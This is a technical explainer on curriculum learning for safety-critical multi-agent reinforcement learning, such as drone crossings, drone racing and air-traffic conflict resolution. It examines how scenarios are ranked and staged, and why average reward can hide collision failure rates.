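# Curriculum learning for safety-critical multi-agent control

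## What a training curriculum is, and what reliability means for controlled systems

Curriculum learning trains a machine-learning system on a planned sequence of problems, usually from easy to hard. Engineers use it to train, among other things, controllers for machines that share a space with other machines, such as drones, aircraft, road vehicles and warehouse robots. For example, four delivery drones might have to cross the same square of airspace at about the same time, each starting from a different side, on routes that meet in the middle. Each drone runs its own controller, senses only nearby traffic, and must reach the opposite side without passing too close to another drone. The controllers learn by practicing in a simulator. A curriculum could start with two slow drones in a wide space and add the others later, rather than start with all four at full speed in a tight space.

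Researchers already work on full-scale versions of this problem. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single controller trained with four drones flew real drones in races, including some against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national drone racing champion. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues simulated a denser crossing in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), with 20 delivery drones from two companies flying four routes over Frisco, Texas. The routes merge at two points and intersect at a third.

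### Several learners in one space

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. A policy is the learned rule that maps what a drone observes to what it does, and at the start of training it is close to random. The drone acts, and after each step the simulator returns a number, the reward: positive for reaching the far side, negative for a near miss or for wasted time. One run from take-off to finish is an episode. The total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, is the return. After each batch of episodes the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high return become more likely. In symbols, it searches for the policy π with the largest expected return

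J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

For several cooperating learners the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

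- a set of agents, here the four drones;
- a set of states, each a full description of where everything is and how it moves, with a probability distribution over starting states;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function, which gives the whole team one number for a state and a joint action;
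- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- a horizon (the number of steps in an episode), a discount factor, or both.

No drone sees the state. Each has a local policy that maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action, and the joint policy is the collection of these local policies. Restricting each drone to its local history makes the problem far harder than ordinary control. Suppose a drone has three actions (slow down, hold, speed up) and a sensor with two readings (clear, traffic), and an episode lasts five steps. There are 31 possible observation histories, so one drone has 3³¹ deterministic policies, or about 600 trillion. Four drones have around 10⁵⁹ joint policies. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which roughly means that the worst-case effort grows doubly exponentially, so practical algorithms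 look for good policies rather than the best one.

In a Dec-POMDP, all agents share one reward. In the Frisco simulation, each drone earns its own reward and the two companies do not share their policies with each other, so the simulation is a partially observable stochastic game, a broader class that includes Dec-POMDPs.

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use everything in the simulator, including the true state and the other drones' policies. A common design is to train a second network, the critic, which estimates expected return from this full information and guides the updates to each drone's policy. The critic is not used in flight, and each drone acts on its own observations. One central controller for all drones would avoid this split between training and execution, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially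 with the number of drones. If 20 drones have three actions each, the controller must choose from about 3.5 billion joint actions at every step.

Training several learners at once is harder, partly because each drone's environment includes other drones that are also changing. Suppose drone A learns to avoid drone B by climbing, because B always flies level. If B then learns to climb too, A's habit causes near misses. Amato describes this non-stationarity for the simplest method, in which each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of the environment, and notes that such learning may never converge. According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), centralised training reduces the problem because the extra information stabilises learning while other agents' policies change.

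A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agent earned it. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots pushing one large payload towards a goal. Near an obstacle, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If the payload hits the obstacle, a shared penalty also punishes the two robots that were acting correctly, and the team can deadlock. The effect grows with the size of the problem. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), training with shared or individual rewards reached high success as task density varied, but on large grids the shared-reward version diverged and failed to learn.

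Joint success is also rare under an untrained policy. When Sharifi and colleagues let both companies' drones choose their speed changes at random, which is roughly how an untrained policy behaves, fewer than 4 in 20 finished their route. If drones arrived independently at that rate, all four drones in the small example would arrive in about one episode in 650, and a team of 20 would almost never all arrive. A team rewarded only when every drone arrives would therefore have almost nothing to learn from. One way around this is to reward drones individually. Each Frisco drone earned a bonus for its own arrival, and the drones' policies learned without a curriculum.

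Starting with fewer drones would ease all of these difficulties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes such a scheme for congested tasks with more than four agents. Two agents learn together, then others join one at a time. Each newcomer learns from scratch while the earlier agents' policies stay fixed. This keeps the newcomer's environment stationary, but it also prevents the earlier agents from adapting to the newcomer.

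### The parts of a curriculum

Curriculum learning is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, trace it to the early 1990s, when Elman applied it to grammar learning (1993) and Sanger to robot control (1994). Animal trainers had long used a similar method called shaping. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues showed that ordering training examples from simple to complex could improve learning speed and performance on new examples, and theirs is the paper usually cited for the method. Narvekar and others brought curriculum learning to reinforcement learning as an explicit framework in 2016, and the 2020 survey set out the terms that most later work uses.

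A scenario specifies the layout of the training environment, the number of agents, and their starting positions, goals and behaviour. The target distribution is the mix of scenarios on which the finished policy has to work. A curriculum is a rule that changes which scenarios the policy trains on as training proceeds. Narvekar and colleagues define a curriculum more generally as a directed graph without cycles. Each node holds a set of training experience, each arrow shows which set must come first, and all paths end at the target task. In most work, the graph is just an ordered list. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, which starts children on a five-by-five board with only pawns, then adds the king, and continues through larger games up to full chess.

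The survey divides curriculum learning into three parts, the first of which is task generation, or creating easier scenarios. A designer can shrink the problem (two drones instead of four), start episodes close to success (drones already near their destinations), or restart practice from a few steps before a mistake. Practice on a badly chosen task can leave the policy worse at the final task, which the survey calls negative transfer.

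Sequencing means ordering the scenarios and deciding when to move on. A stage is a period of training with a fixed set or distribution of scenarios, and the advancement test is the condition for leaving it. Designers commonly end a stage when performance stops improving or after a fixed number of episodes. A person can fix the whole order beforehand, or an algorithm, called a teacher, can choose the next scenarios based on the learner's results.

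The remaining part is transfer, carrying over what the policy has learned. It sounds automatic, but with a growing number of agents it is not. A drone that senses three neighbours receives more numbers than a drone that senses one, and an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *From Few to More*, met this problem in the video game StarCraft II, where they went from battles of 5 units a side to 10 and then 15. They tried three remedies:

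- They kept stored experience from the smaller battles, padded it with zeros to the larger size, and mixed it into later training.
- They added a term to the training objective that draws the new policy's choices towards those of the old one.
- They redesigned the network so that it encodes each neighbour separately and pools the results, which lets the old network serve directly as the starting point for the next stage.

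The attention layer in the Frisco drones similarly turns any number of nearby aircraft into a fixed-length summary. The policy keeps changing after each transfer and can get worse at earlier scenarios, which researchers call forgetting.

Some authors use the word "curriculum" for a schedule that changes the learning algorithm's settings rather than the difficulty of the task. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a roadside computer to steer connected vehicles through an intersection, first on recorded traffic and then in the driving simulator CARLA. They call the simulator phase a three-stage curriculum, with exploration, guided and autonomous stages. The limit on how far an update may move the policy is five times a base value in the first stage, twice the base value in the second, and dependent on the success rate in the third. The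 learning rate also follows the success rate. The number of vehicles in each episode, however, is drawn uniformly between one and the same maximum throughout. The scenarios never get harder, so this is not a curriculum in the ordinary sense. Drawing scenarios at random from a wide range, without ordering them by difficulty, is called domain randomisation.

Exploration settings affect which situations the vehicles get into, so staging them arguably counts as a curriculum under the survey's very general definition, in which a curriculum orders individual pieces of experience. The experiments cannot settle this, because no comparison removes the staged settings alone. The full system converged in about 250 episodes, against more than 800 for a version without the recorded-traffic phase, but this speed-up is not evidence for or against curricula.

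### Effectiveness and reliability

Narvekar and colleagues list four measures of a curriculum's benefit over direct training, which means training on the target distribution from the start. They are the time the policy needs to reach a given return, its final performance, its initial performance on the target task, and the total reward it collects during training. All four concern effectiveness, meaning the average return or the share of tasks completed. A drone operator also needs to know the policy's reliability, measured by its failure rate, which is the probability that an episode from a stated distribution contains a defined unsafe event. Greater effectiveness does not imply a lower failure rate.

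The unsafe event needs to be defined as carefully as the distribution. Sharifi and colleagues count a near mid-air collision when two drones come within 100 metres of each other, and give a milder penalty for separations between 100 and 500 metres. A pass at 150 metres is therefore not a near mid-air collision under their definition, but it would be if the threshold were 500 metres.

A large penalty for collisions does not guarantee that the policy with the highest average reward is also the safest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that, even with a penalty of −100, an agent may still choose a collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose a fast crossing earns 10 and a slow one earns 8, and the fast policy collides in 1 percent of episodes while the slow one never does. The fast policy averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, which is more than the slow policy's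 8. The penalty would have to exceed 190 for the slow policy to have the higher average. If the fast policy collided in only one episode in a thousand, the penalty would have to reach almost 2,000. The rarer the collisions, the less a fixed penalty separates a safe policy from a slightly unsafe one. For this reason, many methods record a cost, a signal separate from reward that counts unsafe events. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises return while keeping expected cost below a set limit.

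The payload experiments of Zheng and colleagues show that a policy can be more effective at its task but less safe. With one obstacle in the way, a standard algorithm trained only on reward reached a mean return of 133.7 and delivered the payload in 75.7 percent of episodes. Their own method, which also limits contact with the obstacle, had a mean return of 125.8 and delivered the payload in 42.2 percent. But the payload touched the obstacle in 89.6 percent of episodes with the reward-only method, against 18.0 percent with the constrained one. The reward-only method delivered the payload without any contact in 8.8 percent of episodes, and the constrained method did so in 35.6 percent. These are averages over six seeds, which are the random starting points of training runs. The difference in return is about as large as the spread between seeds, while the difference in contacts is many times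 larger than its spread. With three obstacles, the constrained method had contacts in 82.6 percent of episodes, so a failure rate means very little without the distribution of conditions it was measured under.

The Frisco simulation gives a similar result for drones in shared airspace, though it compares pairs of policies rather than single ones. When both companies flew learned policies, the mean reward was −1.41 on the study's scale, with 0.22 near mid-air collisions per episode. When the company with the weaker drones followed fixed rules instead, the mean reward fell to −1.76 and near mid-air collisions fell to 0.006 per episode, though that figure rests on a handful of events. Sharifi and colleagues attribute the lower reward to inefficient speed changes under the fixed rules. The two companies also finished their deliveries sooner with the safer pairing, in 6.6 and 7.6 minutes instead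 of 7.2 and 8.9. Neither this study nor the payload study used a curriculum. They show only that the system with the higher return can also have the higher failure rate, which is a good reason to ask for both numbers when someone reports that a curriculum helped.

Per-drone success rates can also hide how many episodes include a failure, which is what matters to whoever is responsible for the airspace. When two learned policies were paired, 97.75 percent of drones completed their mission. But each near collision removes two of the 20 drones in an episode, and there were 0.22 near collisions per episode, so up to 22 percent of episodes could have contained one.

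Safety during training differs from the safety of the finished policy. Under random speed changes the Frisco drones had about eight near collisions per episode, and a learning policy starts from roughly that level. In a simulator these failures use up computing time. On real aircraft they would be intolerable, so training on hardware requires limiting failures from the first episode. However, a low failure count during training is weak evidence that the finished policy is safe, especially under a curriculum, where the early episodes are easy by design. Two slow drones in a wide space may never come near each other, but that is little evidence of how four fast ones will behave. Measuring the finished policy's failure rate requires fresh episodes drawn from the target distribution after learning has stopped.

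Some methods aim at both kinds of safety at once. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the controller into two levels. A learned policy picks a short-range waypoint for each drone, and a fixed lower-level controller turns it into motion, altering any command that would bring the drone closer to a neighbour than a safety radius plus braking distance. The lower level does not depend on what the policy has learned, so it protects the drones at every time step from the start of training. Policies trained with three agents and three obstacles kept almost perfect safety rates with up to 21 agents or 21 obstacles. The safety guarantee depends on the paper's stated assumptions and on a model of how the drones move and brake.

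## Choosing which features of a scenario to make harder

A designer can make the four-drone crossing easier by removing drones, starting them near their destinations, enlarging the airspace, or letting them fly through each other without harm. Each choice lets the policy practice one part of the task but postpones another, which usually includes some kind of conflict with other traffic.

| Feature | Easy version | What the policy can learn there | What it leaves out |
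|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | One drone, or two | Flying to its own goal, giving way to one other drone | Groups in which every drone reacts to several others |
| Traffic density | The same drones in a larger space | Encounters one at a time | Conflicts where avoiding one drone leads into another |
| Geometry and clearance | Wide gaps, few obstacles | The route, basic flight control | Precision |
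| Distance to the goal | Short trips | The final approach | Long trips with many encounters |
| Starting states | Mid-route, well spread out | The middle and end of the task | A crowded start |
| Visibility and collisions | Others invisible or harmless | Fast flight alone | Avoidance of any kind |

### Adding agents

A curriculum can start with as few as one agent. In *CM3*, Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018) argue that agents that cannot yet reach their own goals rarely encounter situations where cooperation matters, so a whole team exploring at once learns little about it. They first train one agent alone, then put copies of it into the full team. In a navigation task with conflicting routes, the complete method, including 1,000 solo episodes, converged more than 15,000 episodes sooner than agents that learned independently from the start. A version that skipped only the solo stage also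 did worse than the complete method in this task, in simulated lane merging and in a board game, with three runs of each.

Agents that train alone do not learn to handle conflicts with other agents. The best solo route is often a straight line to the goal, and these routes cross when several agents share the space. One variant in the same experiments kept the solo stage but removed the part of the algorithm that credits each agent for its effect on the others' goals. Its agents quickly learned to reach their own goals, but they collided often and could not sustain a cooperative solution.

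Other schemes start with a small team and enlarge it. Wang and colleagues found that independent learners trained with such a curriculum could win their largest StarCraft II battle, while those trained directly on that battle for the same total of 7.5 million steps never won. When moving to a larger team, reloading the old network worked better than reusing stored experience or imitating the old policy. In a second game, MAgent, the armies grew from 10 to 50 a side in steps of ten. Agents trained by independent Q-learning with the curriculum killed all 50 opponents with about 20 survivors on average, compared with 32 kills and fewer than one survivor without it. With PPO, the curriculum raised kills from 4 to 23, but almost no agents survived either way.

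Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, double the number of agents at each stage. The plain version clones every agent and continues training. Its weakness is that the agents that do best in a small group may not be the ones that adapt best to a large one, so the full method adds selection:

1. Train K separate sets of agents for each role at the smallest size.
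2. Double the numbers by joining sets in pairs, where a set may also pair with a copy of itself. This gives K(K+1)/2 larger sets for each role. With Ω roles there are (K(K+1)/2)^Ω ways to combine them into a game.
3. Continue training in some or all of these games in parallel.
4. Score each set by its average reward in games with sets from the other roles, keep the best K for each role, and return to step 2 until the population reaches its target size.

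One test game has two roles, sheep and wolves, and K = 2, so each doubling produces nine games. The population grew from 3 sheep and 2 wolves to 24 and 16, with 100,000 episodes in the first stage and 50,000 in each later one. Plain doubling did about as well as direct training with the same kind of network at 6 sheep and 4 wolves, and did better only in the larger games. With selection, the sheep in the largest game earned ten times the reward of the best sheep trained without a curriculum, when both faced wolves from the full method. Scores also varied less across three seeds than with plain doubling. But nine parallel games take about nine times the simulation of one, so part of the advantage over plain doubling may come from the extra attempts. The selection score is average reward, so a designer worried about rare collisions would have to add them to the score.

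*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) trains robots to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel, using a curriculum that freezes the earlier agents while each new one learns. Each robot leaves a virtual scent trail that the others can read. With both the trail and the curriculum, four robots made 115 successful trips per episode and eight made 110. Without either, independent learners made 99 trips with three robots and 35 with eight. The paper tests the curriculum's separate effect with at most five robots, which could still jam the tunnel when they had only the trail but did not when the curriculum was added.

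The robots avoided the jam partly because two of the five stayed idle. The total hardly changes between four robots and eight, so the extra robots added nothing beyond being able to keep out of the way. Staying idle is sensible in a crowded tunnel, and ants do something similar. A delivery drone that never takes off also avoids every collision, so a fleet operator would need to count deliveries per drone as well as crashes.

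Adding agents can make a task harder without making it a harder safety problem. In *AC-MASAC*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a lead drone and its followers in five stages, from one follower and no obstacles to five followers and three obstacles. Each new follower started as a copy of an existing one. The final average reward was about 82 percent higher than with direct training in the hardest setting. But only one of the four steps changed the number of followers without also changing the obstacles, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The extra followers also made formation flying harder, but the policy had no incentive to keep them apart. The reward contains no penalty for collisions between drones, and a follower earns the full formation bonus anywhere within 40 metres of the leader, however close it gets. An episode ends only when the leader arrives or a drone hits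 an obstacle.

### Networks for a changing number of neighbours

Some designs keep the number of inputs the same for any team size. The tunnel robots read only their own status and the trail in neighbouring cells. *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) limits each drone's view to its nearest neighbours and raises the number of drones continuously during training.

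Padding reserves a slot for every possible neighbour and fills the empty slots with zeros. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a policy with ten slots hit gates more often than it hit opponents, and performed worse than policies that could not see opponents. The order of the slots is arbitrary, so the same traffic can produce many different inputs, which the network must learn to treat as equivalent.

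Wang and colleagues' shared encoder removes the dependence on order. They tried pooling its outputs with a sum, a mean and a maximum. The sum worked best in StarCraft II, while in MAgent the maximum worked best with two of the four learning algorithms. A mean loses the number of neighbours, since two identical neighbours give the same result as one. A sum keeps that information, but as the group grows it can produce values far outside the range seen in training.

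Attention replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. In the network of Long and colleagues, agent i summarises the others as

vᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ fⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(βᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(βᵢₖ),

where fⱼ is the encoding of agent j and βᵢⱼ is a learned measure of how relevant j is to i. A drone on a converging path can therefore count for more than one flying away. The weights always add up to one, so attention of this kind can lose the number of neighbours just as a mean does, unless the designer supplies it separately.

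To move from one agent to several, Yang and colleagues keep the single-agent network intact and add a second network that processes observations of other agents and feeds into one of the first network's hidden layers. Designers also disagree about what to reset between stages. Liu and colleagues keep the policy but restart the critic, because its estimates apply to the old task. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026), which trains a single drone, moves from sparse to dense obstacles and resets the policy's output layer while keeping the layers that process the drone's surroundings. This makes the drone explore again instead of repeating the behavior it learned among sparse obstacles.

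### Space, distance and collisions

The number of agents and their density are separate choices. Sixteen drones in an airspace four times as large as the original square have the same average density as four drones in the square, and a drone that senses only nearby traffic would have a similar number of neighbours in either. Wang and colleagues build on the observation that a large scenario often looks like a small one to an agent with limited vision. Yang and colleagues found that vehicles trained in pairs could cope with much heavier simulated traffic. Putting the sixteen drones into the original square instead quadruples the density, and a drone may then have to avoid two others at once.

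Obstacle density is a popular choice because it is easy to measure. In *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), the difficulty level is the percentage of ground that obstacles occupy, and robots move up or down the levels according to their performance. This percentage does not capture how the obstacles are arranged. A few large blocks in one corner may not obstruct any robots, while a thin wall with one narrow gap occupies little ground but forces them all through the same opening. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) takes a drone from an empty track to a cluttered one. *LEARN* (2025) draws a new obstacle density at random for each episode with several drones, which is domain randomisation rather than a curriculum.

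Short trips give the policy frequent successes, but they also reduce its exposure to traffic, so a policy can look safer simply because its trips are short. If each encounter independently carries a 1 percent chance of collision, a trip with one encounter fails 1 percent of the time and a trip with ten fails about 9.6 percent of the time.

The simulator's response to a collision is another feature to choose. *IMAGINE* (2026) reports that when episodes ended at any collision between agents, a rule meant to encourage avoidance, the agents learned to stand still. In *LEARN*, colliding drones bounce apart and lose 20 to 80 percent of their speed, so the episode continues and the policy is also trained on recovering from collisions.

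A designer can also soften the penalty for a mistake. Shi, Liu and Peng (2022), in *CURO*, do this for failed cooperation. In their pursuit game, two predators earn 10 if they grab a prey together, and lose 2 if one of them tries alone. If the partner joins in with probability q, trying is worth

10q − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 2,

which is negative whenever q is below one in six. Untrained partners seldom grab at the right moment, so both predators can learn never to try. With the penalty set to zero, trying is worth 10q and costs nothing when it fails, so the agents can discover the joint action before the penalty returns. In a harder version that needs three predators at once, a standard algorithm trained directly learned nothing useful. The same algorithm with the curriculum solved the task, in an experiment with five seeds.

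Leaving collision penalties out of early training is riskier. Drones that train without one can learn routes on which they collide, and then have to unlearn them once the penalty is added. This is a reason to start with safety limits in place and tighten them, as a later section describes.

### A worked example from drone racing

The 2026 racing curriculum changes three features over the course of training:

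- Opponents are invisible at first, and the learning drone passes straight through them. Later they become visible and solid.
- The gates shrink from twice their nominal size to the nominal 1.5 metres. A drone that passes one metre off-centre clears the wide gate, but would miss the opening of the final one.
- At first only 5 percent of episodes begin at the race start, and most others begin from states sampled around the track. By the end, 95 percent begin at the start, where the drones line up one metre apart and head for the same gate.

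The early episodes therefore teach fast solo flight around the whole track, and the later ones add precision and traffic. The same study also tested policies trained only to fly alone. Those policies had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but when four copies of one policy raced each other, they took the same line and had an 85 percent chance of colliding at the first gate.

The main method trains against earlier copies of the policy and a fixed pool of 20 other policies. This kind of difficulty is covered in a later section. In races of one to eight drones flying identical copies of a policy, the method's average crash rate was 23.30 percent, compared with 77.99 percent for the solo-trained policies. Its drones completed an average of about 90 percent of the race with four on the track, the most used in training, and 56 percent with eight.

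A separate test mixed policies from five training methods in the same races. Four saved versions from each method formed a pool, from which 1,000 line-ups of four were drawn. Each line-up raced 64 times from different starting positions, for a total of 64,000 simulated races. The main method again completed the largest share of its races, and its average lap was only 0.03 seconds slower than that of the solo-trained policies. Most crashes were between drones, except with the padded network.

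There were far fewer real flights. In three races between four autonomous drones, the average completion was 90.87 percent, or 229 of 252 gate passages, so at least two of the 12 flights ended early. A policy that crashes late can still have a high average completion. A drone that hits the last of 21 gates scores 95 percent, although an operator would count the flight as a failure.

None of these comparisons includes the main method without its curriculum. They are good evidence that training with varied opponents reduces crashes, but they don't measure how much the invisible opponents, wide gates and changing starts contributed.

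### Ranking scenarios before training

Most designers rank scenarios by judgement. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a simulator for several drones, includes a tool that adjusts the difficulty level after each episode according to recent results. The user has to write the function that defines each level, so the tool will follow the user's ranking even if it is wrong.

Several researchers have tried to measure difficulty. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) runs many untrained controllers with random weights and examines the spread of their scores. By design, it does not reduce difficulty to one number. *Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and Arumugam, 2021) proposes a single number, the fraction of all deterministic policies whose value falls below a chosen threshold. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) also starts from untrained policies, but checks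 its measure against the results of learning algorithms, which is closer to what a curriculum designer needs to know.

Ebadulla, Hindlatti and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Based Complexity Metrics for Multi-Agent Curriculum Learning*, offer a measure specifically for coordination:

C = 0.4H + 0.3I + 0.3O.

H is the entropy of close encounters, −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e), where p(e) is the share of all close encounters that involve the pair of agents e. I is the interference, 1/(1 + 2d), where d is the average distance to the nearest other agent. O measures competition for goals and is zero when there are at least as many goals as agents.

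For drones with separate destinations, this formula depends mostly on the number of drones. Two drones form a single pair, so H = 0. If they pass at an average distance of 0.4 in the study's units, C is 0.17, and reducing the distance to 0.1 raises C only to 0.25. With four drones at an average distance of 0.4 and all six pairs meeting equally often, C is 1.20. The formula therefore rates a close pass between two drones as far easier than a wider crossing of four, although the close pass may carry a higher risk of collision.

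On 15 test tasks, the measure had a correlation of 0.952 with difficulty, while ranking by simple parameters such as agent count had a correlation of 0.412, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). This is weaker evidence against designers' intuition than it looks, because "difficulty" in that test meant how badly agents with random policies performed, and Ebadulla and colleagues chose the three weights to fit the same rankings. Random performance can also mislead. Drones that move at random may seldom reach a narrow passage in the middle of an airspace, so they rarely collide there, whereas a policy that has learned to fly towards its goal reaches it on every trip. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026) is about the problems with this approach.

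The training results do not settle the matter either. In a walking task for several robots, Ebadulla and colleagues report a 56-fold improvement over random ordering, but this is the ratio of two negative rewards, −190.58 and −3.39. Adding 200 to both rewards would reduce the ratio to 21 without changing any behaviour. In a navigation task, the run using the measured order completed 93 percent of its task sequence, against 53 percent for the run ordered by simple parameters, but its final reward was lower (−7.4 against −5.2). The two runs may have ended on different tasks, which would make their rewards incomparable.

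A rough order can still be useful. In *IMAGINE*, agents that trained on every level at once failed to learn stably, while agents that trained on the levels in the designers' order built up skills that carried over. But the order that suits learning may not match the order of danger, because none of these measures ranks scenarios by how often a trained policy fails in them. Agent count can even rank tasks in the wrong order, since some get easier with more agents, as a later section shows.

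Shi and colleagues test candidate scenarios by training on them. They start with the mildest penalty, train until learning levels off, then transfer the result to the target task and train again. If the return there is not much better than that of direct training, they try the next harsher penalty. This lets them measure what transfers instead of guessing at difficulty, but it requires a full training run on the target task for every candidate.

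## Setting the stages and the test for moving on

After ranking the scenarios, the designer has to group them into stages and choose a rule for moving from one stage to the next. In the drone crossing, training might start with two drones, and the designer has to decide when to add the other two. Adding them too early exposes the policy mostly to jams and collisions that it cannot yet learn from, while adding them too late wastes training time on a problem the policy has already solved. Recent systems have used four kinds of rule: a fixed number of steps, a minimum success rate, a success rate with a margin for uneven results, and a success rate combined with a limit on collisions.

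### A fixed number of steps

A fixed schedule changes the stage when the step counter reaches a set value, regardless of how well the policy is doing. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) uses such a schedule to train a simulated car to follow a route through a town. The car is the only learner and there is no other traffic, so every collision is with a fixed object. Training lasts 500,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, or about seven hours of driving.

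| Stage | Starts at step | Route length | Time allowed on the sidewalk before the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10–20 m | No limit |
| 1 | 60,000 | 20–40 m | 2.25 s |
| 2 | 150,000 | 40–70 m | 2.0 s |
| 3 | 250,000 | 70–100 m | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 350,000 | 100–150 m | 0.7 s |

The reward also changes between stages. Early on it mostly favours progress towards the goal, and later it gives more weight to staying on the route and obeying traffic lights.

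A fixed schedule gives every run the same curriculum, so runs are easy to compare and no run can get stuck at a stage. But Saleem and Kim acknowledge that the schedule does not adjust to how quickly a run masters each stage. They put two other driving systems through the same stages. One reached its goal in 10 percent of episodes on the shortest routes, moved on anyway, and managed 5 percent on the longest. The other began at 100 percent, had dropped to 30 percent by stage 2, and finished at 10 percent. CORAL reached the goal in all 20 episodes recorded at stage 4. The three systems had different sensors and rewards, so the gap between them is not evidence about the schedule. But almost any success threshold would have held the two weaker systems back, and it is unknown whether more practice on short routes would have helped them.

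Saleem and Kim also trained versions of CORAL with one or both schedules held at the stage 4 setting throughout. They tested each version on the same 100 long routes.

| Route schedule | Reward schedule | Reached the goal | Average share of the route covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 99% | 96.4% |
| On | Off | 72% | 89.8% |
| Off | On | 90% | 90.2% |
| Off | Off | 55% | 87.1% |

Only the route schedule changes the scenarios, so only that part is a curriculum in the ordinary sense. It added 17 points of success when the reward stayed fixed and 9 points when the reward changed as well. The reward schedule added 35 points without the route schedule and 27 with it. A lack of practice at the final task does not explain the lower success of the version with neither schedule, because it practised on the longest routes for all 500,000 steps, while the full system did so for only the last 150,000.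 Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference of 9 points could easily come from the seed.

The schedule also moved the car to the next stage before it had learned to stop at red lights. The reward first includes traffic lights in stage 2, where the car ran 15 of the 21 red lights it met. It then moved on to longer routes, and the finished policy still ran 347 of 986 red lights across eight towns. A success threshold would not have detected this problem either, because an episode counts as a success when the car comes within three metres of its destination, regardless of what it did on the way.

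### A required success rate

In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) move to the next stage only when the policy succeeds often enough. They train one aircraft to reach a waypoint in a simulated airspace 400 kilometres across, with three flight levels. The other aircraft, called intruders, fly straight along fixed routes at constant speed and never react, so only one aircraft learns. Every 30 seconds the policy observes the three nearest intruders and picks one of 27 combinations of heading, speed and flight-level changes. The policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a choice of manoeuvre over ten refinement steps. They chose this design because it can keep several ways to resolve a conflict available at once.

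The curriculum has twelve stages. Stage k has k routes and 3k intruders, so traffic grows from 3 intruders to 36. The distance that counts as a loss of separation also grows, according to

d(k) = 4.5 + 0.5(k − 1) kilometres,

which reaches the operating standard of 10 kilometres at stage 12. A near mid-air collision is always a pass within 0.2 kilometres at the same flight level. The policy advances when at least 90 of its last 100 training episodes at the current stage are successes. For this test, a success means reaching the waypoint with no loss of separation and no near mid-air collision.

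Because the definition of a loss of separation changes, a 90 percent success rate represents a different level of safety at each stage. A pass at 5.8 kilometres counts as safe in the first three stages but as a failure from the fourth onwards. The protected zones around the intruders cover about 0.04 percent of the airspace at stage 1 and about 2.4 percent at stage 12, roughly 60 times as much. A policy's success rate can therefore fall after it advances even if it flies exactly as before, and a policy that holds 90 percent from stage to stage has improved a great deal. To track safety through such a curriculum, a designer could also score every stage against the final 10-kilometre standard.

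A success threshold also treats all failures alike. Ten failures in 100 episodes could be ten flights that ran out of time or ten near mid-air collisions, and the policy would advance in either case.

Li and colleagues tested the finished policy in 1,000 episodes at each of three traffic levels. It reached its waypoint in every episode with 24 intruders, in 96.9 percent with 36, and in 94.1 percent with 48, which is a third more intruders than in the last stage. Near mid-air collisions occurred in none of the episodes with 24 intruders, 0.3 percent with 36, and 1.2 percent with 48. These success rates can't be compared directly with the 90 percent in the advancement test, because a flight in the final evaluation counted as successful even if it lost separation on the way. At 48 intruders, 2.8 percent of episodes included a loss of separation.

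They also trained the same system without the curriculum, on dense traffic with full penalties from the start. The results with 48 intruders were worse on every measure:

| | With the curriculum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the waypoint | 94.1% | 87.6% |
| Lost separation at least once | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Near mid-air collision | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Ran out of time | 4.7% | 9.5% |

This is useful evidence because it reports unsafe events separately and shows the curriculum reducing them. If both rates come from 1,000 episodes, they correspond to 12 and 29 near mid-air collisions, a difference that chance variation among test episodes would rarely produce. Chance variation among training runs is harder to rule out, because Li and colleagues report no repeats of the version without the curriculum. In separate experiments with five training runs per setting, the full method did average almost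 the same success and collision rates as in the table. The comparison also removes the growing traffic, separation distance and penalties together, so it doesn't test whether 90 percent was a good threshold.

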